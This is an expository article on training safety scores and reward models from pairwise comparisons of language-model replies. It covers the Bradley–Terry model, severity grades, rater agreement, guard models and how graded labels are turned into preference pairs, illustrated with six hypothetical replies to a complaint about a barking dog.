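# Training safety scores from pairwise comparisons of replies

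## What a safety score is

A safety score is a number that a trained model assigns to a language model's reply, with higher numbers for safer replies. The prompt is the text a user sends, and the reply is the text the language model writes back. Developers use safety scores to pick among possible replies, block unsafe ones and train language models to write fewer of them.

A two-way label, safe or unsafe, is more common than a score. Most guard models, the programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm, still return such a label (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026, *FlexGuard*). This kind of label is easy to act on, but it puts a tactless remark in the same class as instructions for violence. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) objected that safety "is not simply a binary opposition". Their public dataset of 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, grades each harm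 by how serious it is.

A safety score can rank the remark and the instructions. One way to produce such a score is to show people or models two replies at a time, ask which is safer, and train a model to score the safer one higher. But each comparison records which reply is safer but not by how much, so the score may not distinguish mild from severe harm.

### Six replies about a barking dog

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour's dog barks all night and asks how to make it stop. Six replies, described in general terms, range from harmless to severely harmful.

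| Reply | What it contains | Severity grade |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Suggests talking to the neighbour, keeping a log of the noise and, if that fails, complaining to the local authority | 0 (safe) |
| R2 | Declines to discuss the matter and offers no help | 0 (safe) |
| R3 | Gives reasonable advice but insults the neighbour along the way | 1 (minor) |
| R4 | Urges the user to post the neighbour's private details online so that strangers will harass them | 2 (moderate) |
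| R5 | Urges the user to injure the dog | 2 (moderate) |
| R6 | Gives instructions for an attack on the neighbour's building that could kill the people living there | 3 (severe) |

A severity grade is a judgement of one reply on an ordered scale, here from 0 to 3. The three harmful levels come from Ji and colleagues. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It can hurt an individual badly or a group to a limited extent, and the government or professionals need to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

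The grades in the table follow common sense more closely than they follow the detailed guidelines of Ji and colleagues. Under those guidelines, abuse of a single unprotected animal with little social impact is minor, so R5 might get a 1. The death of one person can still count as moderate, and even R6, which threatens one building, could be graded below severe. Grades depend on the guidelines that raters use, so a score trained on those grades also depends on how the guidelines define severity.

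### Absolute labels and pairwise labels

A rater is the person or model that judges a reply. A rater can give a single reply an absolute label, such as "R3 is unsafe" or "R4 has grade 2", or compare two replies to the same prompt with a pairwise label, such as "R3 is safer than R4". *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a record of pairwise data as a prompt, two replies and the rater's choice between them.

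The rater need not be human. For *HarmProfile* (2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini did the comparing. Its instructions ask which of two replies is more harmful, taking account of how specific and complete each one is and how much real-world harm it could do, and they allow a tie. (The replies in that case answer the same type of harmful request, which is looser than the same prompt.)

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports both safe/unsafe labels and pairwise comparisons collected for Meta's chat models. Both replies were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons and both were safe in another 47%, so a safe/unsafe label separates the two replies in only 18% of the pairs. The pairs with two safe replies may hold little information about harm, since a rater who sees nothing wrong with either has to choose on other grounds. The pairs with two unsafe replies are more interesting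 because the rater still picked the better of two bad answers, a choice that the label alone would not record.

Most guard models can report a probability that a reply is unsafe, but this probability is a poor measure of how harmful the reply is. Ding and colleagues tested this with three levels of strictness: a strict platform that blocks anything beyond benign, a loose one that blocks only high and extreme harm, and one in between. Although they chose a new probability cut-off for each level, the guard model Qwen3Guard's F1 score on replies (a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms) was 14.8% lower at its worst level of strictness than at its best. Ding and colleagues built a competing scorer, so they had a reason to look for this weakness, but the result is what one would expect, because a classifier's certainty that R3 contains an insult has no bearing on how bad the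 insult is.

Absolute labels can also produce a number if they come in more than two levels. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safeguard for Southeast Asian languages, assigns the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to five labels running from safe to harmful, and averages them using the model's probability for each label. If the model splits its probability evenly between the middle label and the top one, the reply gets 0.75. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) likewise turns a five-level label into a continuous risk score. SEA-Guard fixes the distances between labels in advance, so each step up the scale counts the same whether or not the harm grows by equal steps. Pairwise training learns the distances from the data instead, which has its own complications.

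### From comparisons to a number

A reward model scores replies so that another model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. When its training data are judgements about safety, that number is a safety score. Although the reward model is trained on pairs of replies, it can score a single reply when it is used.

Nobody tells the reward model what number R3 should get. The training data contain choices, so the method needs an assumption that ties choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

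**P(A judged safer than B) = σ(s_A − s_B)**

Here s_A and s_B are the safety scores of replies A and B, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, σ(0) = 0.5, so raters are equally likely to call either reply safer. Suppose R3 scores 3 and R4 scores 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88, so the model predicts that raters will call R3 safer 88 times in 100.

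The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 103 and 101 predict the same choices as 3 and 1. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) therefore describes the scores as recoverable only up to an additive constant. For the same reason, comparisons alone cannot determine the score at which replies become unsafe.

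The other property is that odds multiply along a chain. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) derives the whole model from this property alone. A score difference of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. If R3 leads R4 by 2 and R4 leads R6 by 2, then R3 leads R6 by 4. The odds for R3 over R6 are 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55 to 1, and the predicted share is 0.98. This lets a reward model rank replies that no rater saw side by side.

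The gap between two scores measures how reliably raters choose one reply over the other, which is related to how much worse the other reply is but not the same. For example, careful raters might pick R3, the insult, 99 times in 100 over R4, the call for harassment, and just as often over R6, the attack on the building. If the formula is fitted to those two comparisons alone, it gives a gap of about 4.6 for each, so harassment and mass violence get the same score. Direct comparisons of R4 with R6 would separate their scores. Whether a score reflects severity therefore depends a good deal on which pairs the raters see.

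### Three uses, with different demands

The simplest use of a safety score is to choose among candidate replies. A language model writes several replies to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*) generates eight candidates and shows the one with the best combined score for quality and rule-following. Only the order of the scores matters for this use because, as Sun and colleagues point out, any transformation that keeps the order leaves the winner unchanged. Errors in the size of the gaps between scores therefore don't affect the choice.

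Blocking is more demanding. An operator sets a threshold and withholds every reply on the wrong side of it. A strict platform might block R3 and everything worse, while a relaxed one might allow the insult and block only R4 and worse. As a real example, Ding and colleagues note that X permits consensual adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities forbid it. With a score, each operator can move the threshold, but this works only if a given score stands for about the same degree of harm on every prompt. Comparisons between two replies to one prompt do not guarantee this.

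The score can also serve as a reward in training. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes a reply, receives the score and is adjusts so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The size of the gaps between scores matters here because training raises the average score. If the helpful R1, the insulting R3 and the murderous R6 score 3, 1 and −3, a policy model that always gives R3 averages 1, while one that gives R1 half the time and R6 the other half averages 0. If R6 scored 0 instead, the order of the three replies would be the same, but the second model would average 1.5 and beat the first. A score that ranks every reply correctly can therefore still reward the wrong behaviour if it understates severe harm.

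Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, go further and argue that safety classifiers are unfit to serve as rewards, because their outputs cluster near 0 and 1. That suits a filter but gives a policy model little guidance in between. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since some current recipes use two-valued rewards. The recipe in *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), for models that handle images as well as text, gives every unsafe reply −1 and every safe reply 0.6. It deliberately doesn't grade safe replies by helpfulness, because finer grades would give the policy model more of the judge's quirks to exploit. This is a fair argument for coarse rewards among safe replies, but among unsafe replies they hide real improvements. R3 and R6 both get −1, so a policy model that moves from attack instructions to a mere insult gets no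 credit for it.

### Why one number is rarely enough

R4 and R5 have the same grade and could easily have the same score, yet one violates a person's privacy and the other hurts an animal. The overall ranking doesn't help an operator who wants to know what went wrong or who has a special rule about personal data. Many systems therefore add dimension classifiers, which each detect one kind of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm. FlexGuard, the scorer from Ding and colleagues, returns a harm category along with its risk score, and so does the guard model in *SafeAtlas-VL*.

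Different kinds of harm often occur separately. Ji and colleagues labelled their data for 19 categories of harm and measured how often these occurred in the same answers. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, but most pairs of categories had low or negative correlations. Whether a reply is acceptable also depends on the setting. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a reply that suits a creative-writing assistant but breaks a financial firm's compliance rules. A single ranking fixes in advance how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others, while classifiers leave part of that decision to the operator.

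The division of labour is sensible. A classifier for privacy violations will flag R4 but will not show whether it is worse than R5 or better than R6, so the operator still needs the ranking.

### Where the method comes from

The statistics are much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry proposed their model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalled that the work grew out of taste testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire quickly. In an early example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in one of ten comparisons, while the other judge preferred it in seven of ten. Bradley traced most of the apparent difference between diets to the disagreement between the judges. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same model for chess players in the late 1920s, as Hamilton and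 colleagues recount, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the model to train neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices and a policy model to maximize the predicted reward. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

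Work on chatbots split "better" into helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for each, and found that a model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. R2, the flat refusal, shows how that can happen, because it is as safe as R1 but useless. Bai and colleagues mixed the two datasets to train a single model. Later that year, Glaese and colleagues trained one model on raters' preferences and another on rule violations. In 2023, Touvron and colleagues gave Llama 2 separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) paired a helpfulness reward with a cost, which is a safety score with the sign reversed, so that higher means more harmful.

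## Judging degrees of harm by comparison

R2 refuses to discuss the barking dog, while R3 gives reasonable advice but insults the neighbour. Many raters will pick R3 if asked which reply is better, because it helps the user, but they should pick R2 if asked which is safer. If they grade each reply for severity instead, R2 gets a 0 and R3 a 1. A reward model trained on the "better" answers would score the insulting reply above the refusal, and the data would contain no sign that this was a mistake.

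A developer therefore has to choose which question to ask raters before collecting labels. The choice affects how often raters agree and how much of what they record is about harm.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

Dai and colleagues compared asking raters one combined question with asking them two separate ones. In their usual procedure, a rater first checks each reply against 14 categories of harm and labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. The rater then ranks two replies to the same prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. For the comparison, raters instead gave a single overall preference between replies from the first round of the project.

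Raters agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, but on only 61.65% of overall preferences. These differences matter more than they seem to, because two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. If all pairs are equally hard and each rater picks the more popular reply with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The agreement rate for safety then gives p = 0.79, and the rate for overall preference gives p = 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, these values correspond to gaps of about 1.3 and 1.05 between the scores of the two replies, so overall preferences produce scores that are closer together than safety judgements do.

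Raters also agreed with the researchers more often when asked separate questions. In a 10% sample, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

Raters disagreed on a third of the pairs even when they were asked only about safety. The question probably had no good answer for some of those pairs, since 41% of the pairs in the first round contained two safe replies.

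Dai and colleagues also trained a policy model on the combined preferences. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under their own method. Both the training methods and the labels differed, so the question raters were asked may explain only part of that gap.

### What overall preference records about harm

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how closely overall preference is related to harm. It analyses judgements from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians assess medical answers without knowing which language model wrote them. A clinician picks the better of two replies and also rates each one from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. A rating of −2 means the reply is dangerous or seriously misleading, and −1 means it could mislead or leaves out something important. The full dataset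 has 26,804 comparisons from more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries, covering 13 models.

For 5,162 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues could set a clinician's preference beside the same clinician's harmlessness ratings. The preferred reply had a lower harmlessness rating in 4.0% of cases and no higher rating in 46.0%. They stress the larger number, and conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But the 46.0% includes the 4.0%, so most of it consists of ties:

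| Harmlessness rating of the preferred reply | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Higher than the other reply's | 54.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% |
| Lower | 4.0% |

When clinicians rated one reply as more harmful than the other, they preferred the less harmful one in 54 of every 58 cases, or 93%. The same calculation for accuracy gives 97%. Preferences therefore matched the harm ratings better than the paper's title suggests.

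The 93% figure doesn't show how well a direct question on safety would have worked, because clinicians chose the better reply rather than the safer one. The same clinician also gave both the preference and the ratings, and may have rated a reply generously on everything because they liked it. One clinician's preference would probably match another clinician's ratings less often.

Ties in harmlessness are the main difficulty in training a safety score from these data. A reward model treats every pairwise label alike, so if a clinician prefers the clearer of two equally harmless replies, the model still learns to give that reply a higher safety score. This could happen in the 42% of pairs that were tied. Some ties may hide differences too small to show on a five-point scale, but according to the clinicians' own ratings, their preferences in those pairs rested on something other than harmlessness.

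Elhassan and colleagues tried to find out what determined the preferences by predicting each one from different sets of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help predict the choices and approaches 1 when they predict every choice. Harmlessness and accuracy together reached 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588, while refusing or escalating a case contributed almost nothing (0.0002). They call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and take the result as a sign that presentation outweighs safety.

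That reading is too harsh. All the features together reached 0.731, far less than the sum of 0.551 and 0.588, so the two sets mostly carry the same information. Completeness is also hardly superficial in medicine, where a missing warning can hurt a patient. Length is more worrying, because preferred replies were longer on average and a policy model can easily learn to write more without becoming any safer.

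The paper also compares whole models, but this evidence is unclear. It reports a correlation of −0.61 between each model's preference ranking and the share of its replies with a harmlessness rating of −1 or −2. If the ranking is plotted as preference strength, preferred models get these low ratings less often, which would contradict the paper's argument. If it is plotted as rank, with 1 for the most preferred model, preferred models get them more often.

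The paper's data on twelve models show no clear link between a model's popularity and its harmlessness in either direction, since the correlation between scores and failure rates is only −0.06. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on 18.0% of ratings, the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 7.2%, and the least preferred, GPT-4o, on 15.7%. The models also faced different cases, and some had to interpret heart traces, which nearly all of them got wrong.

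### Comparing items or rating them one at a time

The clinicians' preferences and ratings differ in both question and format, because the preferences compare overall quality and the ratings score harm on an absolute scale. Testing the effect of format alone requires asking the same question in both formats.

The most careful test of this kind concerns sentiment rather than harm. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. Twenty workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, other workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Both methods used the same number of annotations, about 64,000.

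In best-worst scaling, a rater sees a set of replies and picks the most harmful and the least harmful. If the set is R1, R3, R4 and R6, and the rater picks R6 as the most harmful and R1 as the least, those two choices order five of the six possible pairs, all except R3 and R4. A reply's harm score is the share of times raters chose it as the most harmful, minus the share of times they chose it as the least harmful.

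To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the annotations at random into two halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. Averaged over 100 splits, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. The gap was far wider for difficult items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

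One problem with ratings is that people give them inconsistently. When the same worker rated the same term twice, minutes to days apart, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, and the average difference in those cases was 1.27 points. Ratings differed more often when more time had passed between them.

This result is limited evidence about harmful replies, for two reasons. Reading four items and making two choices takes more work than rating one item, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure that extra work. It hardly matters with single words, but with replies of several hundred words it could cancel much of the saving. Scores can also be reliable but wrong, because if every rater is drawn to longer replies, both halves of the data will share that bias and still agree.

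*Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to offensive language, collecting best-worst judgements on 6,000 Reddit comments from 725 crowd workers in the United States. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six workers judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgements. Split-half reliability was 0.88, which is lower than for sentiment, though whole comments are harder to judge than single words. The study had no rating-scale arm, so it shows that people can grade offensiveness reliably by comparison, but not that they do it better than with a scale.

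Hada and colleagues give a good reason to expect an advantage from comparison. After reading several vicious comments, a rater may no longer see a moderately offensive one as offensive, but can still tell which of two comments is worse.

Unlike most safety datasets, *Ruddit* also mixes comments from unrelated conversations in its sets of four, so all 6,000 comments end up on one scale from −1 to 1. Comparing replies only within a single prompt doesn't produce a scale shared across prompts. Raters could compare replies to different prompts, but they would have to read a separate prompt for each reply.

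Comparisons also did better than ratings in more recent studies in other fields. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements both ways. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with the extreme scores of 1 and 5 making up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports the same advantage in a much smaller test, in which eight participants judged image captions. The study converted each person's ratings into comparisons and dropped the ties. This removes many close calls and should raise agreement for the ratings, but direct comparisons still produced more agreement.

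Theory also favors comparisons. A rater who compares R4 and R5 has to put them in order, even if they would get the same grade. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that comparisons need far fewer answers than discrete ratings when the ranking has to be fine-grained. Earlier work that found ratings better assumes a continuous scale.

Comparison has its own weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a paper on language models as evaluators, warns that seeing two replies together can magnify trivial differences such as tone. Comparisons can also form a cycle, with A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model can only average over the conflicting judgments.

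The format may even change what raters pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a test in which annotators scored replies from 1 to 7, either singly or two at a time. Although the scale was the same, the rankings from the two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties may partly explain why the figure is so high. The proposed explanation is that people look for different qualities when they can see a second reply. The annotators were judging general quality, and their criteria might shift less if they were asked a narrower question about harm.

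### How raters use a severity scale

A developer may still prefer severity grades, because they record how bad a reply is. But the grades are useful for this only if a higher grade from a rater reliably means more harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests of this and applies them to two public datasets. In one dataset, crowd raters from different ethnic, age and gender groups scored AI-generated images from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and experts with written guidelines labelled the same images safe or unsafe. The other contains 107,620 online comments with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4.

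Each test compares a group's ratings with a two-way reference, which comes either from the experts or from all the other crowd raters. The ordering test asks whether each step up the scale means more harm. Let p(s) be the share of items with rating s that the reference calls unsafe. The test adds up how far each p(s) rises above the highest share reached at lower ratings:

**Ordering total = Σₛ Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₛ₎ [p(s) − max(p(0), …, p(i))]**

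On a 0–4 scale, the total is at most 6, so dividing it by 6 gives a result of at most 1. Negative results count as 0. Suppose a rater's shares for ratings 0 through 4 are 5%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 90%. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 mean the same thing for this rater, and the result is 0.57. If the shares instead rise with each rating, from 5% to 25%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the result is 0.72.

The discrimination test measures how likely a randomly chosen unsafe item is to have a higher rating than a randomly chosen safe one.

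**Discrimination = Σₛ P(rating < s, given safe) × P(rating = s, given unsafe)**

This measure treats the ratings as comparisons and counts ties as failures. A rater can do well on it while using the middle of the scale carelessly.

The results show that ordering and discrimination are separate skills. Measured against the experts, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering results, but their discrimination results were about as good as those of other groups. For example, as East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the share of images that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently. Common statistics would not have revealed this difference. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, correlated strongly with the discrimination results (above 0.7), but on the comments dataset it had almost no correlation with the ordering results (below 0.1).

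A group's results depend on who supplies the reference, so low results don't show that its members are bad raters. When the other crowd raters supplied it, Black groups had the lowest results on both tests. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a crowd's collective judgement may overlook harms that historically marginalised groups notice and that the experts' guidelines covered. On the comments dataset, LGBTQ+ raters and raters who considered religion important matched the crowd's ordering less well, and raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two tests combined.

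Comparisons would remove one source of these differences, raters' habits in using the scale. A rater who never uses the grade 3 can still say that R4 is worse than R3. But a rater who thinks injuring an animal is worse than exposing someone's private details will put R5 below R4 in any format. Mishra and colleagues did not collect comparisons, so their data cannot show how much of the variation comes from these habits and how much from different views of harm.

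### Language models as raters

Many developers now get their labels from language models, which are cheaper than people, but the same questions about format apply. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge relative harm. Pairs of students put 984 prompts to three small language models and ranked each set of three replies from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful), giving 0 to any harmless reply. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then did the same ranking task.

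The measure of similarity was rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The language models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 with the students and between 0.70 and 0.79 with one another. On 85 prompts that two of the researchers also ranked as experts, the students scored 0.66 with the experts, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.57. People also found more replies harmful than the models did. The gap was smallest for the replies of one small model, of which students marked 61% as harmful and Sonnet marked 56%.

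These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. But the pattern of agreement is still a useful warning. If language models agree with each other more than they agree with people, a second model is a weak check on the first.

Newer models still disagree a good deal about some kinds of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models a list of yes/no questions about the same replies, including whether each reply was safe. One set of 300 replies concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another set of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar dangers.

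| Replies in English | Raw agreement on "safe" | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated advice and automated decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Violence, crime and similar | 92.0% | 0.60 |

The corrected figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement of 73.8% can be no better than chance. If the judges call about 85% of replies safe, two judges who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time.

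Much of the disagreement may come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the replies about advice and decisions unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Judges who disagree in this way about where "unsafe" begins could still rank the replies in the same order, but the study did not include comparisons that would test this.

Other inconsistencies are harder to justify. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded replies about regulated advice without changing their substance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts only 77.9% of the time. It also called one English reply safe but its Hindi translation unsafe because the translation lacked a warning, even though the English version lacked it too. Training on labels like these would make a reward model respond to wording and language as well as harm.

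In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) checked severity grades against comparisons, though for household hazards a robot might cause, not for replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated the severity of every hazard, such as wiping a hot stove burner, from 1 to 10. Their rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. Farag and colleagues averaged the two ratings and divided the hazards into four grades.

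They then drew 30 pairs of hazards with different grades, five for each combination of grades, and three colleagues judged which hazard in each pair was worse. The majority agreed with the grades in 28 of the 30 pairs (93.3%). With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 98%. The pairs were also fairly easy, since half of them skipped at least one grade, such as a low hazard paired with a severe one. GPT-5.2 judged every pair of hazards with different grades and agreed with the grades in 84% of them. So language models can produce a sensible coarse ordering of physical dangers. These comparisons don't test whether they can order two hazards within a grade, or two replies whose harm depends on what a reader does with them.

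### Choosing a question for each purpose

The best-supported way to rank replies to the same prompt is to ask raters which one is safer and to ask about helpfulness separately. Dai and colleagues got more agreement that way, and many of the overall preferences in the clinicians' data may have nothing to do with harm. Asking for an overall preference makes more sense when the replies are already safe and the developer wants the most useful one. A "no difference" option keeps raters from inventing a distinction between R1 and R2, but some people overuse it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

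Raters have to judge replies individually if their judgments will be used to decide what to block, because comparisons do not show how harmful a reply must be to count as unsafe. In the two-stage procedure of Dai and colleagues, the same rater labels each reply as safe or unsafe and compares the two. Combining these tasks adds little work because the rater has to read both replies anyway.

Severity grades are the most direct source for measuring how much worse one reply is than another, but they need safeguards against differences in how raters use the scale. *Goldilocks* (2021) describes an annotation tool that shows raters previously graded items as reference points. Raters also give a lower and an upper bound for each new item, which lets them express doubt. For harmful replies, R3, R4 and R6 could serve as fixed examples of grades 1, 2 and 3.

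Another remedy is statistical. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020) breaks hate speech into several components and has raters answer a graded question about each. A model then combines the answers into one continuous score, while estimating and correcting for how each rater tends to interpret the questions. Mishra and colleagues object that such models force everyone's perceptions onto a single scale and treat what does not fit as error. The objection is serious for harm. If a group rates a certain insult as more harmful because its members are the usual targets, a correction for strictness could remove the information the developer needed.

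Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, note that best-worst scaling may be impractical in ordinary industrial annotation, where teams usually label one item at a time. Such teams can still obtain comparisons by pairing replies to the same prompt that received different severity grades.

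## Turning graded labels into pairs

Turning severity grades into pairwise labels takes four steps:

1. Sample several replies to each prompt from one or more language models.
2. Have a rater give each reply a severity grade.
3. Pair up the replies to each prompt and keep the pairs whose grades differ.
4. In each pair, label the reply with the lower grade as safer.

The six replies about the barking dog make 15 pairs. Two of these are ties, because R1 and R2 both have grade 0 and R4 and R5 both have grade 2. The other 13 are usable:

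| Grades compared | Pairs | Number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | R1–R3, R2–R3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | R3–R4, R3–R5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | R4–R6, R5–R6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | R1–R4, R1–R5, R2–R4, R2–R5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | R3–R6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 3 | R1–R6, R2–R6 | 2 | 3 |

Six pairs are one grade apart, five are two apart and two are three apart. Eight of the pairs compare a safe reply with an unsafe one. A reward model could get all eight right by giving R3, R4, R5 and R6 the same low score, so it can't learn degrees of harm from them. It has to learn those from the other five pairs, in which both replies are unsafe.

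The method is cheap, since six grades yield 13 labels. But the labels are not 13 independent judgements. If a rater mistakenly gives R3 a 3, the labels for R3–R4 and R3–R5 both reverse, and R3–R6 becomes a tie. (An operator's written policy can also supply pairs if it ranks kinds of reply from best to worst.)

### What to do with ties

Most developers can drop ties, because the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for them. But doing so loses the information that the two scores should be close. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often puts sizeable gaps between the scores of tied items, while a version that allows for ties pulls those scores together.

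One such version, by Rao and Kupper, appears in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). If d is the score of reply A minus the score of reply B, then:

**P(A judged safer) = σ(d − α)**

**P(B judged safer) = σ(−d − α)**

**P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)**

α sets how common ties are, and α = 0 gives the ordinary model. With α = 1.61, which matches the setting in *Reward Lightning*, two replies with equal scores tie 67% of the time. The chance of a tie falls to 38% when the scores differ by 2 and to 8% when they differ by 4. Training on a tie therefore pushes the two scores closer together.

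Treating replies with the same severity grade as ties is risky. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that statisticians developed tie models for contests in which ties are uncommon and mean that the players are nearly equal. Two replies with the same grade can differ considerably in severity, because each grade covers a wide band. Ties declared by human raters might suit these models better, but *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports a lack of datasets containing them.

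In the example, the tie between R1 and R2 is worth keeping. Both replies are harmless, so the tie teaches the reward model that a refusal is no safer than good advice. R4 and R5 are also tied but may differ a good deal in harm, so it is better to drop that pair or ask a rater to compare them.

### Grades or direct comparisons

Only a direct comparison can put R4 and R5 in order. Ji and colleagues tell their raters to pick the safer of two replies even when both are at the same severity level, unless the content is very similar. In one of their examples, two replies explain how to steal classified information from a government database. Both are severe, but the raters still marked one as safer.

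Direct comparison takes more work, since ordering six replies pair by pair can take up to 15 judgements, and it may not give better labels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had the language model Llama-3.1-70B label replies in both ways. They then trained policy models on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model. They got an average benchmark result of 43.45 when each reply was scored alone and paired afterwards, against 41.47 when replies were compared two at a time. They suggest that reading two replies at once overloaded the labelling model.

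That result conflicts with the studies of human raters, who were more reliable when they compared items. The results may differ because the raters differed, or because He and colleagues measured general quality instead of harm. A sensible compromise is to grade every reply and directly compare only those with the same grade.

### Which pairs to keep

Pairs with a wide gap are easier to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that small errors in the estimated scores can easily flip the order of two replies with similar scores, though this matters less with more training data. Some developers therefore set a minimum gap. For the Chinese preference dataset *COIG-P* (2025), results improved as the minimum rose to 2.0 points and worsened beyond that. In experiments by He and colleagues, gaps of 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 9 worked best.

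These findings do not justify dropping pairs that are one grade apart. One grade on a scale from 0 to 3 covers a third of the range, as does a gap of 3 points on a ten-point scale. A minimum gap of two grades would leave seven pairs in the example, and only one of them, R3–R6, would compare two unsafe replies. The reward model would then have no evidence about whether R4, the call for harassment, belongs nearer to the insult or to the attack.

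He and colleagues also recommend pairs in which both replies are good. Following that advice in safety work would remove the pairs from which a model learns severity. The advice may also make little difference to general quality, since *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that the gap between two replies had much more effect than whether both were good or both were bad.

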